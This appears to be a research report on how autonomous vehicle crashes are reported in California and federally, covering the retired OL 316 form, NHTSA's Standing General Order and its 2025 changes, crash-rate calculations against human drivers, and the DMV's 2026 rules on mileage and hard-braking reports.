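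Video is a better check on the car's movements, but the company controls it. On October 10, the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the car touched the pedestrian. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a six-camera version without the low front views that most clearly showed the impact and the dragging. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the nine-camera video that day. The DMV got this video only after a severe crash and a direct request, whereas a routine OL 316 came with no footage.

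The rules for deployed vehicles in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also provide for a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. That data could help establish whether a car braked too late, but it would not have included the dragging, which came after the impact.

Bystanders sometimes report what companies do not. When NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16, 2023 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. Outside investigators can also describe a crash in much more detail than any form does, but the scope of their work may be narrow. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the October 2 crash from the external investigation reports and noted that safety engineering recommendations were outside the reports' scope.

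### A crash rate that misleads

The OL 316 had no box for mileage, so researchers who want a crash rate have to find the miles elsewhere, usually in the annual disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million miles for test vehicles from December 2024 through November 2025. The DMV's list has 136 collisions for those 12 months: 85 reported by Waymo, 40 by Zoox and 11 by other companies. (Two further files contain only narratives for crashes already on the list.) The resulting rate is about 15 crashes per million miles, or one every 66,000 miles.

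| Twelve months | Collisions on the list | Test miles | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 88 | 4,498,066 | 19.6 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 136 | Just over 9 million | 15.1 |

The crash count includes crashes with a person driving, but the annual mileage reports cover only miles in autonomous mode. Of the 256 older reports that Goodall read, 57 involved a car that a person had been driving all along. If the same share applied in 2025, excluding those crashes would lower the rate from 15.1 to about 12 per million miles. The true share for 2025 may be quite different, and finding it would require opening the 136 files.

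The drop from 19.6 to 15.1 could have happened without any improvement in the cars. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. A change in which companies did the driving could also lower the rate. In Goodall's data, other vehicles hit Cruise's cars from behind about four times as often per mile as they hit Waymo's, so the combined rate would fall if Cruise drove less and Waymo drove more, even if neither company's cars improved. The DMV's announcement does not break down the 9 million miles by company, and the department warns that the annual reports are not designed for comparing companies.

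The 15.1 figure also isn't a crash rate for robotaxis, because both its crash count and its mileage exclude commercial driving. Dividing Waymo's 85 test crashes by all its miles, including commercial ones, would make its cars look much safer than they are. Adding the commercial crashes but not the commercial miles would make them look less safe than they are.

### Comparisons with human drivers

The national figure that the Associated Press used in 2015, about three property-damage-only crashes per million miles, leaves out the many small crashes that people never report. A rate of 15.1 therefore looks worse beside it than it would beside a count that included them. Among the volunteers in Goodall's comparison, rear-end strikes alone occurred 3.6 times per million miles, more often than all the crashes in the national figure.

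McCarthy (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Accident Data Analysis*, tried to account for crashes that human drivers don't report. The study counted the crashes in OL 316 reports from 2015 to 2020 that happened in autonomous mode or just after a disengagement, then divided that count by the miles driven in autonomous mode. For human drivers, it used a crash frequency that the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute had adjusted upward for unreported crashes. As a hypothetical example, if drivers report half of their crashes and the records show two per million miles, the corrected rate is four per million miles.

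Even after the correction, California's test fleet crashed at "multiples of the human crash frequency". McCarthy blamed the human drivers, most of whom had hit the autonomous vehicle from behind, and suggested that they had trouble anticipating its more conservative driving. McCarthy predicted that wider use of the existing technology would probably not reduce crashes in the short term and might increase them.

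The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many crashes people don't report, and that estimate is likely to be least reliable for the scratches and light bumps that companies had to report on an OL 316. San Francisco's dense traffic may also explain part of the excess, as it may explain part of Cruise's high rate of rear-end crashes. The result is best treated as a finding about the early test fleets.

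The matched comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding avoided the mileage problem. They found that automated vehicles generally had lower odds of a crash, but higher odds at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds in turns. Their method shows which circumstances are more common in one group's crashes than in the other's. Without mileage, it can't establish how often either group crashes per mile at dusk. A fleet that did an unusually large share of its driving at dusk could have a high odds ratio without being any worse at driving then. The study also included cars with only driver assistance, which makes its results hard to apply to robotaxis.

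The 2026 study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger dealt with unreported crashes more simply, by counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate in that study was 68 percent lower, so McCarthy's prediction has not come true, at least for Waymo.

One difficulty with this approach is deciding which of a company's crashes are serious enough to include. People do not always call the police when they should, so the human crash rate may be too low and Waymo's advantage may be larger than 68 percent. But if a company understates the damage or an injury in its report, a researcher may leave out a crash that should be counted. The choice of threshold can change results considerably, as it did for single-vehicle crashes in Jang's federal data.

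## How the federal crash order came to replace the state form

When the California DMV retired the OL 316, it adopted the crash report that autonomous vehicle companies had been filing with NHTSA since 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01. The change brought commercial robotaxis under the DMV's crash reporting rule for the first time. The state also stopped receiving many reports of small collisions, because NHTSA had narrowed its order ten months earlier.

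### Which crashes companies report to NHTSA

NHTSA issued the order on June 29, 2021, and six weeks later replaced the original interactive PDF with an online form. The agency explains in its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) that it needs timely crash information to find safety defects. It can decide which crashes to follow up without knowing a crash rate, so the order does not require reports of how many miles a fleet has driven.

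The order applies to companies that NHTSA names on an attached list. The 2021 list had more than 100, including Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, most large carmakers, software suppliers and a transit agency in Livermore, California. Listed companies must report crashes on public roads anywhere in the country, during testing or commercial service.

The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance. An automated driving system can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, and a prototype counts as one even with a safety driver at the wheel. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. California's autonomous vehicle rules don't cover driver assistance, so researchers who compare the federal and California reports have to exclude the Level 2 crashes.

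A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes and the two cars behind it hit each other, the company has to consider whether anyone alleges that the braking contributed to the crash.

For a crash to count under the federal order, the automation must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A crash still counts if a test driver takes over two seconds before the impact, although an OL 316 for the same crash might have only the conventional mode box ticked. Since 2025, a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

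The 30-second rule excludes crashes in which a person had been driving all along. Such crashes made up more than a fifth of the reports Goodall read. The June 2021 incident in which a cyclist fell beside a manually driven Waymo would be excluded, unless the system had been on in the previous 30 seconds.

### Deadlines in 2021 and the changes of June 2025

Under the 2021 order, a company had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. The same deadline applied if the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The company then had to send an update on the tenth day.

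The federal order's one-day deadline began when the company received notice of the crash, which could come from the car, a news story or a lawsuit. The ten-day deadline for the OL 316 began at the collision.

Companies had to report all other crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month, however minor the damage. If they had none to report, they had to file a report confirming that. If a crash scratched the bumper of a California test car in autonomous mode, the company therefore had to report it to both the state and federal agencies.

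The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept it but eased the requirements. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also drops the separate ten-day report, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies also no longer have to file a report every month or report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

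NHTSA also narrowed the trigger for crashes involving vulnerable road users, such as cyclists. A vehicle must now strike the cyclist, whereas in 2021 it was enough that the cyclist allegedly influenced how a vehicle in the crash was driven.

A new damage threshold is the change that most affects counts of minor collisions. For a crash outside the five-day category, the company must file a monthly report if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must report the crash only if its vehicle struck another vehicle or object or was the sole vehicle involved. If another driver bumps into an autonomous car and does $800 of damage, the company usually doesn't have to report it.

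The new limits also exclude some injuries. The OL 316 rule covered any injury, but a passenger's sore neck does not trigger a federal report if the passenger doesn't go to a hospital.

| | OL 316, until April 2026 | Federal order, 2021 to June 2025 | Federal order since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Test vehicles in California | Vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, nationwide | Same |
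| Who was driving | The system or a person | The system, at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to its end | Same, but failed attempts to switch it on also count |
| Automated driving crashes covered | Any injury, death or property damage | Any injury, death or property damage | Serious crashes; damage over $1,000; smaller damage if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Deadline | 10 days after the collision | Serious crashes: one day after notice, with an update on the tenth day. Others: the 15th of the next month | Serious crashes: five days after notice. Others: the 15th of the next month |
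| Content | Three-page form with checkboxes and a narrative | Online form with a narrative | Same |
| Publication | PDFs, with personal details removed | Data files; a company may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields | Same |

The three fields are the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the company designed it for, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, a company brackets the words and sends NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. The public version then has a redaction notice in their place. NHTSA can reject the request, and the 2025 order directs companies to keep requests narrow.

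Researchers relied on the OL 316 narratives to identify late takeovers and to see whom the company blamed, so a redacted federal narrative can be a serious loss. Jang used federal narratives to study how the crashes happened, so not all of them are redacted.

The two systems ran side by side for almost five years. When a California test car crashed in autonomous mode, its company normally reported the crash to both agencies. Matching these reports would show whether the descriptions agree and, from June 2025, which collisions the federal threshold excludes. Researchers who pool the two sources, as Abdel-Aty and Ding did, may count a crash twice unless they match the reports. Duplicates can also occur within the federal data, since NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash with different details.

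### From the DMV's proposal to the final rules

The DMV opened its proposal for comment on April 25, 2025, the day after NHTSA signed the third version of its order. The DMV's proposed text, *Express Terms* (2025), kept a role for the OL 316, with deadlines of 24 hours, five days or 30 days depending on the severity of the collision. It also covered federal crash reports, but the DMV later acknowledged in its Final Statement of Reasons that it was unclear whether companies had to send every report they filed with NHTSA or only those about crashes in California.

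The department revised the text twice and took further comments in December 2025 and from January 21 to February 5, 2026. It adopted the rules on April 28. Most attention went to another part of the package, which lifted the state's ban on autonomous trucks over 10,001 pounds (Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026)).

The final rules contain no OL 316. The DMV said it deleted one part of the proposed collision section because the June 2025 federal requirements would apply in California even if NHTSA rescinded its order. This suggests that the department had wanted the OL 316 mainly as a backup to the federal order and then found a simpler backup.

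The California DMV also wanted better data, and it expects the reports to be more consistent and reliable now that companies fill in an electronic template with fixed field names, formats and units. Researchers will no longer have to extract the data from PDFs.

Many of the objections the DMV recorded came from the industry and concerned other kinds of reports. Companies opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that test drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons, so disengagements are less informative about safety than other measures. The DMV agreed and abolished the disengagement reports. Companies now report only takeovers in response to a system failure for cars with a test driver, and immobilized vehicles for driverless tests.

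The new category for test drivers relates more closely to safety than the old one, but it depends on the company's judgment. For example, if a driver takes over because the car seems hesitant, the company has to decide whether the system was failing or the driver was just being careful.

### What sections 227.54 and 228.34 require

Section 227.54 in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* applies to both testing permits, and Section 228.34 in its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies to deployment. Both require a company to send the DMV the full federal report on each crash in California, as a .csv file, within NHTSA's deadlines. Because the DMV requires the "full content", a company presumably cannot withhold a narrative from the DMV even if NHTSA has agreed to keep it from the public. A company with no collisions must report that too, although NHTSA no longer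 requires such reports.

A company applying for a deployment permit to start commercial service must also give the California DMV copies of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA over the previous year.

Section 228.34 would have required Cruise to report its October 2023 pedestrian crash to the DMV. But the department would not have learned from a copy of the federal report that the car dragged the pedestrian, because Cruise left that out of its first two reports to NHTSA.

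The DMV's new power to demand more information could help in such a case. After a collision report, the department may require images, video and data from the 30 seconds before the crash, including the car's speed, its distance from other road users, and the system's braking and steering commands. The list is not exhaustive, so the DMV could also ask for footage from after the impact. Companies must keep the pre-crash sensor data for three years, and the DMV can suspend the permit of a company that fails to answer a formal request for information.

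Under both sections, if NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements continue to apply in California, so companies would still have to report crashes to the DMV. A 2026 Federal Register notice describes the federal five-day and monthly reports as still in force.

California's rules for test cars and commercial robotaxis differ on what happens if NHTSA changes its order. Section 228.34, which covers commercial robotaxis, refers to the June 2025 report "or the equivalent if such a requirement is revised". Section 227.54, which covers test cars, has no such phrase. If NHTSA raised its damage threshold from $1,000 to $5,000, a company could argue that the new figure applied to its commercial robotaxis, while its test cars would still have the $1,000 threshold. A count of crashes across both groups would then mix two damage thresholds.

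The current federal order lasts only three years from April 24, 2025, but neither section covers what happens if it expires. The DMV would probably treat an expired order like a rescinded one, since its rules incorporate the June 2025 version.

### Mileage and braking reports

The new rules also require mileage reports, which researchers need to calculate crash rates. Companies with a testing permit must report each month how far each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads, with separate figures for testing with and without a driver. Companies with a deployment permit report their miles in autonomous mode each quarter and may leave out the identification numbers of privately owned vehicles.

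These miles match the new crash reports better than the annual figures matched the OL 316, because both now cover automated driving. The exceptions are crashes in which someone took over or tried to switch the system on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports do not break the miles down by place or road type, so they can't show whether a high crash rate comes from driving in dense traffic. Goodall had the same problem with Cruise.

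Some test miles from between the last annual report and the start of monthly reporting may also not appear in any regular report. The last annual report covered test miles through November 2025, and the DMV abolished those reports in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies, collision reports under the new rules were due at once, but monthly reporting did not begin until August 26.

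The first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Each quarterly deadline falls on the last day of a quarter, so researchers will have to check which months a report covers before they calculate crashes per mile.

Companies testing autonomous vehicles must also report hard braking, which could help researchers study whether unexpected stops contribute to rear-end crashes. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The company must state what kind of object the system was braking for, or that the system recognized none.

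The reports cover only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so the data will exclude slower city streets. The California DMV chose this limit because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and it wanted to avoid getting too many reports about harmless maneuvers. The data will also exclude commercial robotaxis, because the requirement applies only to testing.

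### The loss of small collisions

The new system can miss crashes that the old one collected. WeRide would now have to report the San Jose crash, in which a pickup scratched its stopped car, only if it expected the damage to exceed $1,000. Woven by Toyota would not have to report the Sausalito crash, because its parked car's automated system was off.

Nobody knows how many OL 316 reports fall below the threshold, because the form had no box for the cost of repairs. The number could be large, since the autonomous vehicle had only minor damage in about two-thirds of the reports that El-Yabroudi and colleagues studied. But minor damage to a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000. Damage to the other vehicle also counts toward the threshold, and the company estimates the cost itself.

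The threshold also distorts the comparison of who hit whom. Suppose other vehicles hit autonomous cars in 80 crashes, and autonomous cars hit something in another 20. If 30 of the 80 cause too little damage to report, 70 of the 100 crashes remain in the data. The share in which the autonomous car hit something then rises from 20 to 29 percent without any change in driving.

A researcher who follows a trend across June 2025 in the federal data, or across April 2026 in California's, could mistake this effect for worse driving, or the fall in the total for an improvement in safety. NHTSA keeps the files from before the June 2025 change in a separate archive, which makes the break easy to find.

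Losing small collisions makes the remaining crashes more comparable to those in ordinary accident records. The match is still imperfect because a robotaxi company must report even a scrape that causes $200 in damage if its own car hit the other one. A fair comparison would leave out small crashes regardless of which car hit the other, so researchers need to know the cost of the damage.

### Public access since April 2026

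Sections 227.54 and 228.34 require companies to send their files to the DMV but do not require the DMV to publish them. Assembly Bill 3061, which was vetoed, would have required publication. NHTSA intends to publish the federal reports, except for the confidential parts, so its data files are the main alternative to the old list of PDFs.

The state's files would still be useful to researchers because, under the DMV's naming system, each file's name shows whether the car was testing with a driver, testing without one or in commercial service. Researchers with access to the files could divide the crashes in each group by that group's miles, which was never possible with the OL 316 alone. They would need to avoid counting serious crashes twice, because an initial report and its later update arrive as separate files. Unless the DMV posts the files, researchers may have to request them under the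 state's public records law, as the Associated Press did for the first OL 316s.
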